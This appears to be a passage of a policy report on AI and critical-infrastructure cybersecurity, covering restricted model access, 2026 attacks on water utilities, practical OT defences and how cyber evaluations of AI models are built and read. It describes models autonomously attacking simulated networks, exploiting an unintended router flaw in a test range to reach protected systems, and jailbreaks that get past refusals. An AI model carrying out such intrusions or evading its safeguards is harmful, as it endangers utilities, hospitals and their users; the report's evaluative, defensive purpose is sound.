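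The price of the model is a smaller obstacle than it was, though defenders still have to pay for engineers. Anthropic initially set Mythos Preview's price, after the free credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 and $40.

Giving other organisations early access can even make more work for small operators. In May Anthropic said the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times as many patches as usual. A hospital still has to test the patches it installs, though its work doesn't grow fivefold because it can install many together. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular warned in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* that struggling patch processes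 would turn into "a giant backlog full of good intentions".

Supporters' most practical answer is to give small operators the results of the model's work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to put Mythos 5 inside security products that operators already use. A hospital might receive an alert or a suggested patch but could not ask the model to write an exploit. This lowers both the risk of misuse and the skill operators need. It works best for operators that already pay a security company, and someone still has to act on the alert.

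A contractor could also use OpenAI's Daybreak to test a utility's systems with the utility's explicit permission, but it is not allowed to pass its access on to the utility. This arrangement may suit both the contractor and the utility if the contractor stays to fix the problems it finds.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class models, on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. But Fable 5 passed some risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The release therefore did not completely end defenders' head start over attackers. Anthropic expected this filtering to block some legitimate security work too, so defenders outside its restricted programme were still at a disadvantage.

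Competitors' models are a better guide to how long defenders' advantage will last. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. OpenAI took about three months. On 1 September it said its Astra model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI restricted those abilities, so defenders kept some of their advantage. They would lose much more of it if a developer released an equally capable open-weight model, because users could remove the safeguards and nobody could withdraw the model. It is unclear whether this has already happened or, if not, when it will.

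Even a few months of early access can be valuable to a company like Mozilla, which can write a fix and send it straight to its users. It matters much less to a volunteer project with a long queue of reports, or to a utility that patches once a quarter.

### Who decides who is protected

Restricted access gives developers considerable power. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company with access may find flaws that its competitors can't. Developers can also earn money from the access they restrict. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but any programme that turns applicants away does so to some extent.

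Supporters reply that someone has to choose who gets access, because an unrestricted release would also help criminals. Developers know their models well and can quickly cut off a user who abuses them. These are good reasons to restrict access, but not to let companies make every choice in private. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be best placed to do this work. In the meantime, developers could publish how many applications they accept and reject in each sector and let rejected operators appeal, neither of which would reveal a flaw or help an attacker.

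Governments can also cut off defenders' access to these models. When the Trump administration forced Anthropic's most advanced models offline in June, all Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, according to Red Hot Cyber. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the administration later warned it could reimpose its export controls. A hospital that relies on a security product built around one model should therefore ask what would happen if that model became unavailable.

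### Extending access to energy, water, transport and health care

Kertai and Castro want the government to extend the kind of AI defences used in Glasswing to energy, water, transport and health care. They propose $500 million in matching credits, joint test environments where agencies and AI developers can try models against realistic attacks, and a channel for giving agencies early warning of AI-enabled attack methods.

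The credits could pay for a lot of searching, but small operators may need money for repairs more. A town's waterworks might not be able to take part at all if it had to provide the matching funds. The August letter's proposal for practical help through trusted security companies suits these operators better, as long as someone pays for the help to continue after the first scan.

Congress could also give priority to the companies that make operators' equipment, since one controller manufacturer might fix a flaw for thousands of water utilities. Each utility would still need someone to install the fix.

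## The case for putting operators' basic security first

Supporters of putting basic security first are most concerned about operators that have nobody to install fixes. These operators can't act on the warnings they already receive, so Gold Eagle's ranked lists or access to a stronger model would do little for them. Supporters want money and rules to focus first on hiring staff, replacing old equipment, separating machinery from office networks and practising recovery.

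Their best evidence is the wave of attacks on water utilities in the summer of 2026. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the FBI, CISA and other agencies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The warning came with STIX files of malicious addresses that security tools could load. An update on 22 July stressed keeping controllers off the open internet. Utilities in at least seven states reported attacks from 27 July onward, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Some had floods or lost water pressure, and a loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

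TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports the agency's count of more than 100 internet-exposed systems. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers were connected directly to cellular modems with no firewall, and some had default passwords or none. The attackers therefore don't seem to have needed a newly discovered flaw.

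More than three months after the April warning, many controllers were still exposed. These attacks don't prove that the warning failed, because utilities that acted on it would not be among the victims, and it isn't clear how many of the victims had read it.

The FBI and EPA's alert does not mention AI, and basic security would have helped whether or not the attackers used AI. But AI makes the weakness more dangerous. Many hackers used to leave industrial systems alone because they are so specialised, and experts cited in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) say AI is dramatically lowering this barrier.

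### Why industrial equipment is hard to patch

Suppose the maker of a town's pump controllers publishes a patch. An office might install a similar patch on its laptops the same day, but the waterworks first has to find out which of its controllers need the patch, and it may not have a complete list. The oldest controllers may have no patch at all.

The utility then has to check whether the patch will disrupt anything else. An outside contractor probably programmed the system years ago, and the utility's staff may not be able to predict how the pumps will behave after an update. Ideally the contractor would test the patch on a spare controller, but a small utility may not own one.

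Next the utility needs a time when it can stop the pumps. It might fill the storage tanks, wait for a night of low demand and have someone ready to run the station by hand. If the update fails, the utility has to get the pumps running again before the tanks run out. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, lists continuous operation, limited time for testing and dependence on old equipment among the constraints that security researchers often overlook.

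Safety approval can add another delay. A radiotherapy machine, or a controller that shuts down a chemical pump before it overdoses the water, has passed safety tests with particular software, so its manufacturer may need to repeat some of those tests before approving a patch. A hospital that installs the patch without approval could lose the manufacturer's support or leave the machine less safe than it was with the flaw.

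Replacing the equipment would solve some of these problems, but industrial machinery often runs for decades and utilities have other things to replace. A manager who has to choose between a leaking main and an outdated controller will usually fix the main. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) estimates that drinking water utilities need $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion over the next 25 years, or $84 billion to $96 billion a year, and utilities also want to keep water affordable.

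### What an operator can do without a patch

The waterworks can protect an unpatched controller by making it harder to reach. Remote staff can connect to a gateway, a separate computer that checks who they are, records what they do, and is the only machine that can reach the controller. The waterworks should also separate its machinery from its office network, so that an employee who opens a malicious email doesn't give the attacker a route to the pumps.

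Finding all the connections may be harder than closing them. CISA (2026) warned in July that attackers were reaching controllers through cellular modems that staff, vendors or contractors had installed, sometimes without documenting them. A technician might have added one to avoid driving to a remote pump station. In August CISA published a guide to finding such equipment.

The utility can also limit which computers connect to a controller. The July update listed 13 new malicious addresses, but the agencies had seen the attackers use only six of them that month, so a firewall that blocks the listed addresses needs constant updating. A firewall that admits only the utility's own engineering laptops blocks all 13 and any address the attackers rent next, though it won't stop someone who has taken over one of those laptops.

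Many controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to their program. The FBI and EPA advise leaving it in the "run" position except during updates. This costs almost nothing, but somebody has to check the program first, because the switch would also lock in an attacker's changes.

Monitoring matters because an attack may not be obvious from the control room. In some attacks before the late-July wave, hackers altered the data on operators' screens and disabled the logic that shuts equipment down or sounds an alarm. Staff can catch this tampering by comparing the controller's program with a trusted copy and checking the screen against a separate gauge. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that operators need to see what is happening in their industrial systems before they add AI to them. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial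 security monitoring, but the altered screens support the argument.

If a controller fails anyway, staff may have to start pumps and open valves by hand. The FBI and EPA found that the harm from the July attacks depended partly on whether a utility could do this. Only 15 percent of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). Staffing one pump station around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time workers. CyberScoop notes that many power plants and water utilities are also losing skilled workers to retirement, and some of those workers may be the only ones who remember how to run the plant without computers.

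Finally, the utility needs a clean copy of each controller's program. It should keep the copy off the network and check it for malicious changes before using it, or it may restore those changes too. It should also practise loading the copy onto a spare controller. During the July attacks, hackers changed passwords and locked staff out, so even a utility with a good backup might have had trouble loading it.

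### How large is the gap between sectors?

Comparable figures on security staff, budgets and protections are scarce, and the federal government has not filled this gap. *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (GAO, 2024) examined 17 federal assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure and found that none measured both how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do. The Department of Homeland Security has paused further assessments during a policy review and expects to finish correcting its guidance by the end of March 2027.

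The available figures suggest a very large gap between big banks and water utilities. JPMorganChase told shareholders in 2019 that it spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and employed more than 3,000 people on it. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had recently inspected did not fully comply with a law on assessing risks and planning for emergencies. Some had never changed their default passwords. These figures are old, and neither JPMorganChase nor the inspected utilities are representative of their sectors, but correcting for this would not plausibly bring a typical water utility close to a large bank.

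Security rules also differ by sector. Federal examiners check banks' security, and companies on the main electricity grid must meet mandatory cybersecurity standards, although local power distributors are mostly exempt. Federal security rules for hospitals focus mainly on patients' data and leave out much of what keeps a hospital running. Water utilities have no equivalent of the grid's standards.

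CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that unequal resources within and between sectors strongly affected how operators could manage AI risks. Finance has responded to this gap more than most sectors. The Treasury Department has worked with companies on AI security tools meant particularly for small and mid-sized financial institutions. A community bank may therefore get help designed for its size, while a water utility with as many employees has to adapt general advice.

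### The OT Cyber Coalition's study

The most detailed recent statement of this view is the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026. The coalition held four roundtables with nearly 70 people from critical sectors, government and the security industry. It made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in three areas: basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences for industrial systems, and operating through disruptions. The recommendations include stronger requirements for manufacturers to design secure products, protection for equipment that cannot be patched, and more money for operators that lack it.

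Roundtables are better at revealing what worries people than at measuring how common a problem is. The coalition's members also stand to gain from some of the recommendations. Its founders include Claroty, Honeywell and Tenable, which sell security products for industrial systems. The recommendations on AI-enabled defences warrant the most caution, because they could lead operators to buy such products. The case for changing default passwords and practising manual operation is easier to trust, because operators can do both without buying much.

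John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, thinks the advice is good but 15 or 20 years late. He told The IT Nerd that operators can't easily replace many old systems, and can't even isolate some of them without serious operational problems. Recommendations that ignore this, he said, don't give operators "a realistic path to improve security today". For example, a utility whose billing software reads live data from its pumps can't just cut the connection. It might install a device that lets data out but no commands in, then find a better solution when it next replaces the software. Strand's objection is a reason to pay for engineers who can work out such compromises on site, instead of sending every operator the same checklist.

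The coalition also wants the government to secure its own buildings. Federal civilian agencies use more than 8,000 buildings with computer-controlled heating, power and locks, including hospitals and laboratories. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that only seven of 22 agencies had fully met White House requirements to list such equipment more than a year after the deadline. One reason is that a facilities team often runs the machinery while the chief information officer runs the network, and neither takes charge of security. The coalition wants CISA to order every agency to name a responsible official. A hospital could do the same at little cost without waiting for an order.

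### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

Even a well-protected waterworks depends on other operators for electricity to run its pumps and a phone network to call in staff when the controllers fail. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which nine large companies launched in February, aims to plan for failures that spread from one operator to another. The founders are three financial companies (JPMorganChase, Mastercard and AIG), two telecommunications companies (AT&T and Lumen Technologies) and four energy companies (Southern Company, Xcel Energy, Consolidated Edison and Berkshire Hathaway Energy). The group grew out of an older one for the same three sectors. According to Utility Dive, federal cutbacks, including those at CISA, were part of the reason for creating the alliance.

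The Alliance has an 18-month plan to study services that several sectors depend on, such as GPS satellites and undersea cables, and to develop a national procedure for responding to several emergencies at once, such as a hurricane and a major cyberattack in the same region. It also plans to help the government counter attackers, partly by sharing more information, and to advise policymakers on laws and regulation. Its executive director, Michele Guido, wants companies to agree before an emergency on who will make the key decisions.

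The Alliance's founders don't include a water utility or a hospital. It plans to choose members with resources to contribute, consult smaller operators, and possibly include water plants and clinics in regional trials. Its chairman, Ben Flatgard, says that small utilities may know less about cybersecurity but are often good at handling crises, and that larger companies can learn from them. His view is sensible, but a town's waterworks would benefit more from an agreement with its electricity company to restore its power early after an attack than from being consulted on a white paper.

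Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, warns that the Alliance could confuse operators if it duplicated or bypassed existing sharing centres. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, says that industry groups may move faster than government but lack its intelligence and the antitrust protection that once came with official partnerships. The Alliance is more useful as a place to plan for shared failures than as another source of warnings, which operators already get from several places.

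### What the June order offers operators

President Trump's June order gives small operators much less than it gives federal agencies. It requires CISA to issue binding directives, but these apply to federal civilian agencies and can't make a private hospital separate its networks or a town replace a controller. Supporters hope operators will copy the directives as good practice.

CISA's help for operators may include access to covered frontier models "where appropriate", but the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order doesn't make clear how the government would fund expanded services for states and local authorities. A utility that wants to replace a controller can't count on the order's grants either, because they are for developers of AI that detects flaws. Under the Federal Register text, the White House budget office only has to determine whether existing programmes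 have money for those grants.

The order's hiring programme, US Tech Force, recruits technologists for the federal government. It could help CISA recover some of the expertise it has lost, but it won't give a rural hospital its first security employee. It might make hiring harder for the hospital if the federal government wants the same person.

The Environmental Protection Agency already runs a cybersecurity assistance programme for water utilities, and CISA has regional offices they can contact. By August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) was reporting growing support for both stricter oversight and more money. Utilities need both. A rule requiring separate networks does little if a town can't pay an engineer, and a grant without a rule may go to a utility that was already planning the work.

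### Is there enough time?

The main objection is that investment in basic security takes years, while AI-enabled attacks are happening now. Congress has to approve the money, utilities have to apply for it, and contractors have to install the equipment. A town that started replacing its controllers today might not finish until several new generations of AI models had come out. A warning could help the town more than a grant application if attackers come next month.

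This is a good argument against relying on replacement, but it applies less to the cheapest measures. A technician can remove an exposed modem, change a password, save a clean backup and turn a key switch in a day or two. If each technician visited two utilities a week, or about 100 a year, reaching all 152,000 public water systems within a year would take 1,520 technicians. Visiting only the roughly 50,000 systems that serve the same residents all year would take 500. The government would have to find and train the technicians, but this is a much smaller job than rebuilding the country's waterworks. It would be smaller still if they started with utilities that scans had shown to be exposed.

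Contractors could speed this up. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had given several victims similar network setups, and this similarity may have helped attackers repeat their success. A contractor that corrected its standard design and then fixed its existing customers' networks could protect many utilities. A grant to that contractor might do more good than separate grants to the towns it serves.

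Another objection is that operators with good security still need warnings. CISA found that attackers were targeting water utilities of all sizes, and told even those with mature security to check for undocumented modems, which routine scans can miss. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) passed this advice on to utilities the next day. Without that advice, many well-prepared utilities would have had no particular reason to look.

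Sharing should therefore not wait until operators have fixed the basics. But the case for spending the next dollar on basic security is strong for small operators. Many of them need technicians more urgently than another bulletin, whereas a large bank with thousands of security staff may get more from better intelligence.

### Why warnings and basic security need each other

The July update asked operators to search their records for connections from the malicious addresses. A utility can't do this without those records, however quickly it receives the addresses. The update also named particular controllers, including Rockwell's CompactLogix and Micro850, but the attacks that began five days later hit Rockwell's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. A manager who checked only the listed models might have decided that the warning didn't apply, even though it covered potentially all controllers exposed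 to the internet. A utility with a list of all its connected equipment could more easily have acted on that broader warning.

Basic security also produces the information that others share. At least one organisation hit in the July wave compared the programs on its controllers, noticed differences across several sites and reported the changes. The FBI and EPA could then tell every other utility to check for them. An operator that doesn't monitor its equipment can't report such changes and may not know it has been attacked.

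A grant for network monitoring at a water utility could also pay to connect the utility to WaterISAC and train someone to report what the monitoring finds. Each warning could begin with one action that a utility without security staff can take that day, such as unplugging a modem, and leave the technical indicators for larger operators and security companies.

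## Can a test predict the danger a model poses to real networks?

Developers use cyber evaluations to help decide whether to release an AI model, and a bank may use them to judge whether defences that kept out human attackers would also stop an automated one. These tests now give good evidence that one model is a better hacker than another. They are a poorer guide to how often an attack on a particular bank or hospital would succeed, mainly because the test networks usually have nobody defending them. Some precautions are worth taking whatever the newest model can do. For example, a waterworks that may have an undocumented modem should look for it today.

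### How testers build an evaluation

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could steal patients' records from a hospital. The tester can't attack a real hospital, so they set up a few virtual machines that imitate a hospital's network and hide a secret string of characters in the records database. The model succeeds if it reports the string. This gives the task a clear end, but makes it simpler than a real theft, in which the thief would have to work out which database was worth stealing and get the data out unnoticed.

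A language model can only write text, so the tester connects it to a program, called a scaffold, that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Some scaffolds also keep notes for the model, so it can still use a password it found six hours earlier. A poorly designed scaffold can make a test understate the model's hacking ability.

A test's budget limits how long the model may work, usually measured in tokens, and how many attempts it gets. If the model needs 80 million tokens to reach the records, a tester who stops it at 10 million will see it fail, but an attacker could pay for more tokens.

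Scoring can be all or nothing, or give credit for each step. All-or-nothing scoring hides near misses, such as reaching the database server without opening the database. Step counts reveal near misses, but they aren't proportional to the damage done. A model that completes 22 of 32 steps may not have stolen any records, and the remaining steps may be the hardest.

The tester also needs a human baseline, which is the time an experienced professional would take to do the same task. A model's success means much less if that time is an hour than if it is a month. Ideally several professionals would attempt the task, but hiring them is expensive, so testers sometimes estimate the time instead.

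### From exam questions to whole networks

The easiest test to run is a set of questions, for example about how a certain attack works. Questions are quick to mark, but they test knowledge, which can be a poor guide to hacking skill. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's model, the model came last among those compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, but was furthest ahead of its rivals in offensive security.

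Capture-the-flag puzzles take their name and format from hacking competitions. A model might be given a login page with one hidden weakness and have to exploit it to read a secret string, called the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has 95 such puzzles. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that on the hardest ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. That difference is within the margin of error. One puzzle required building a tool to decode an unfamiliar program, and GPT-5.5 solved it in under 11 minutes for $1.73.

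Puzzles isolate particular skills, which makes them useful for tracking progress. But a puzzle is guaranteed to contain a weakness, and the model usually has only a small system to search. An attacker inside a hospital's network may face hundreds of machines, with no guarantee that any of them can be compromised.

Other tests use flaws that people have found in real software. ExploitGym has 898 of them, from the Linux kernel, ordinary programs and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model gets a description of a flaw and must exploit the flaw to run its own code. Attackers were in a similar position after Theori published Copy Fail. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 percent. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate from the test's creators that only 60 to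 70 percent of the flaws allow such an attack. If so, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on roughly two-thirds of the flaws that allow it.

ExploitGym also turns off some standard protections, so an exploit that works there might fail on an ordinary computer. Because the model starts with a description of the flaw, its score doesn't show whether it could have found the flaw on its own.

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine its skills. The model may have to find a password on one machine, use it on another and remember hours later what it learned from both. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7 percent of its runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of whole attacks from the security testing company Irregular. Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. Success on a range is much better evidence that a model could carry out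 an attack alone than success on a puzzle, but a range still reflects its designers' idea of what a network looks like.

A range doesn't measure how much a model helps a person. For that, a tester could recruit 40 computer technicians with no hacking experience and let half of them use the model. If eight of the 20 with the model broke into a practice network and only two of the others did, the model would seem to have raised the success rate from 10 to 40 percent. With so few people, even a gap that wide could be luck, so a convincing trial has to be large. The trial may also take so long that a newer model comes out before it ends.

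Trials like this matter because a person can often help a model when it gets stuck. In the UK institute's latest range tests, no one helped the model. Companies' reports of their own experience are a weaker substitute. Palo Alto Networks, for example, said that in under three weeks frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a company to find its weaknesses, but a technician at a small hospital might achieve far less with the same models.

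### What a handful of attempts can prove

A model that fails to break in ten times in a row may still be dangerous. If it succeeds with probability *p* in each attempt, its chance of failing all ten is (1 − *p*)^10. A model that succeeds 26 percent of the time would therefore fail all ten about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10). That 26 percent is the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the success rate, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/10). To get the bound below 1 percent, a tester would need about 300 attempts, all of them failures. At $168 an attempt, a typical recent cost for a long range test, that would come to about $50,000.

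A success rate measured over a few attempts is also very uncertain. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has a measured rate of 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 7 to 65 percent.

For an attacker who can keep trying, the chance of succeeding at least once matters more than the success rate per attempt. In *k* attempts that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the rate per attempt. At 30 percent per attempt, it is 66 percent in three attempts and 97 percent in ten. Readers need to know which of the two figures a developer is reporting. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI counts one of its own ranges as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. By that rule, a model with only a 5 percent chance per attempt would pass 56 percent of the time.

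The formula assumes that attempts are independent. But a hospital that notices the first attempt might change its passwords and make the next one harder. If nobody notices, the attacker may learn something from the failure that helps the next attempt succeed.

Cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $168 and one in four works, each success costs $672. Cost per success can matter more than the success rate, since a criminal may accept nine failures in ten when each failure costs a few dollars.

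None of these statistics measures whether the result would carry over to another network. Twelve successes on one simulated network are strong evidence about that network but only weak evidence about others. A test with many different targets gives better evidence of whether a result would carry over. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38 percent) and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). A gap that large across so many tasks is very unlikely to be due to luck.

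### The UK's first range tests

In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a member of the UK institute's staff explained that it has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and added ranges because it found limits in capture-the-flag puzzles. Its range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first look around to complete control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

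In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

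The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. Its designers had built in a route through the network, nobody was defending it, and it lacked some common defensive tools. The model also wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

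The version the institute tested turned out to be weaker than the one Anthropic gave to the defenders in Project Glasswing. In a later test, a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

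The table shows the complete successes, including those from December's tests on a harder range. Its intervals are calculated from the number of attempts and account only for chance.

| Range | Model | Complete successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
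| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The improvement from three successes to six could be due to luck, since two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Evidence that the newer version was better also comes from Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed, and from other tests.

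### The hardest range

By December the AI Security Institute had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody planted a way into the network.

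*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test network, which had three separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, each with its own Windows accounts. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and automated security software ran on the machines. The model started on a computer with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It could reach the network but had no account in any zone. Its goal was to take control of the research zone's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the chief administrator's password.

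The institute gave the models that goal and no further guidance. The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. None of the institute's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 78 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's is probably below 22 percent, even if it had only 12 attempts, so luck does not explain the difference between these two models.

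GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5.3 hours and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). These costs cover the model's work but not gaining initial access to a victim's network or evading the developer's safeguards.

The institute had switched those safeguards off, which was right for measuring what the models can do, but the public uses a more restricted version. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone running a 15-hour attack would need the model to carry out many requests, so frequent refusals should be a real obstacle. However, an attacker who finds a reliable jailbreak can reuse it, and anyone who stole the model could remove the safeguards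 altogether.

The models were also supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the range's router let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected systems directly. The result doesn't show that either model could get in from outside. The exercise was closer to a test of what happens once an attacker is inside, and attackers often get inside by ordinary means, such as a stolen password or a forgotten modem.

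Other conditions made the range easier to attack than a well-run network. The institute had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes login secrets harder to steal, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked patches issued since September, which would be a serious lapse at a large bank but normal at a utility that patches once a quarter. No staff watched for intruders, and no AI system responded to them.

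Zero Energy was also small and unusually tidy, with no real users and no forgotten old systems. Users and forgotten systems give attackers easy ways in, so many real networks may be easier targets. Zero Energy lacked the cloud services that most organisations use to manage accounts and detect attacks. Those services could make an intruder's work harder or easier, depending on how well staff configure them.

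The Zero Energy result is alarming for a bank because that network had many of the protections that security advisers recommend. The April result was already worrying for a small waterworks, because its network probably looks more like The Last Ones. The attackers who reached so many controllers in the summer didn't need anything as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

Cyber range results cover only a few models, so Epoch AI tried to combine the public evidence on Mythos Preview. In its June review, it assessed the model's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to exploit them, although Anthropic had announced a large improvement in both together.

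Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, into a single index and plotted the scores of successive models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at writing exploits that let an attacker run any code.

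The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly catalogued high- and critical-severity flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mythos Preview came out at the start of that rise, along with up to $100 million in free credits, and companies that spend far more on searching will find more flaws even with an older model. The security startup AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

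Daniel Stenberg's cURL project allows a fairer comparison, because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But cURL is only one project, and among the most thoroughly checked in the world, so the model might do better on neglected code, such as the software in a pump controller.

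Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Fewer false alarms would help Gold Eagle and volunteer maintainers. The claim about severity fits less well with Garrity's finding that Claude rated far more flaws as serious than maintainers did, though Mythos Preview could still judge severity more accurately than earlier models.

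Someone could settle much of this by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, then having reviewers check all the reports without knowing which model wrote each one. Until then, Epoch AI's split verdict seems right. The gain in exploiting flaws is the more worrying half for operators, because it shortens the time between a flaw's publication and an attack.

### Scores that are too high or too low

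A model may score well on a hacking test because its training data included the answers. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 real flaws in V8, and people may have discussed those flaws or published exploits for them online before developers collected the models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on it but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze. Memorization could explain part of the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Testers could check by comparing the model's scores on equally difficult flaws from before and after the end of its training data.

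Memorised answers make a model look more skilled than it is, but they don't always exaggerate the danger it poses. If a hospital still runs software with a five-year-old flaw, an exploit the model remembers works just as well as one it invents. A test on recent flaws is enough for a bank that patches within days, but a test on older flaws may be more realistic for the hospital.

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Saturation is one reason people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". No future model can beat GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate there. Cost and time can still separate the two successful models, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run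 was 61 percent cheaper than GPT-6 Astra's. Testers should keep reporting cost and time even after a range stops being difficult.

Some tests also contain faulty questions. CyberGym tests whether models can crash programs by using particular flaws, but Epoch AI found that about 5 percent of its flaw descriptions were too vague. The instructions also don't make it very clear that the model has to use the flaw described, so a model that crashes the program in a different way may get no credit, even though an attacker would find that crash useful.

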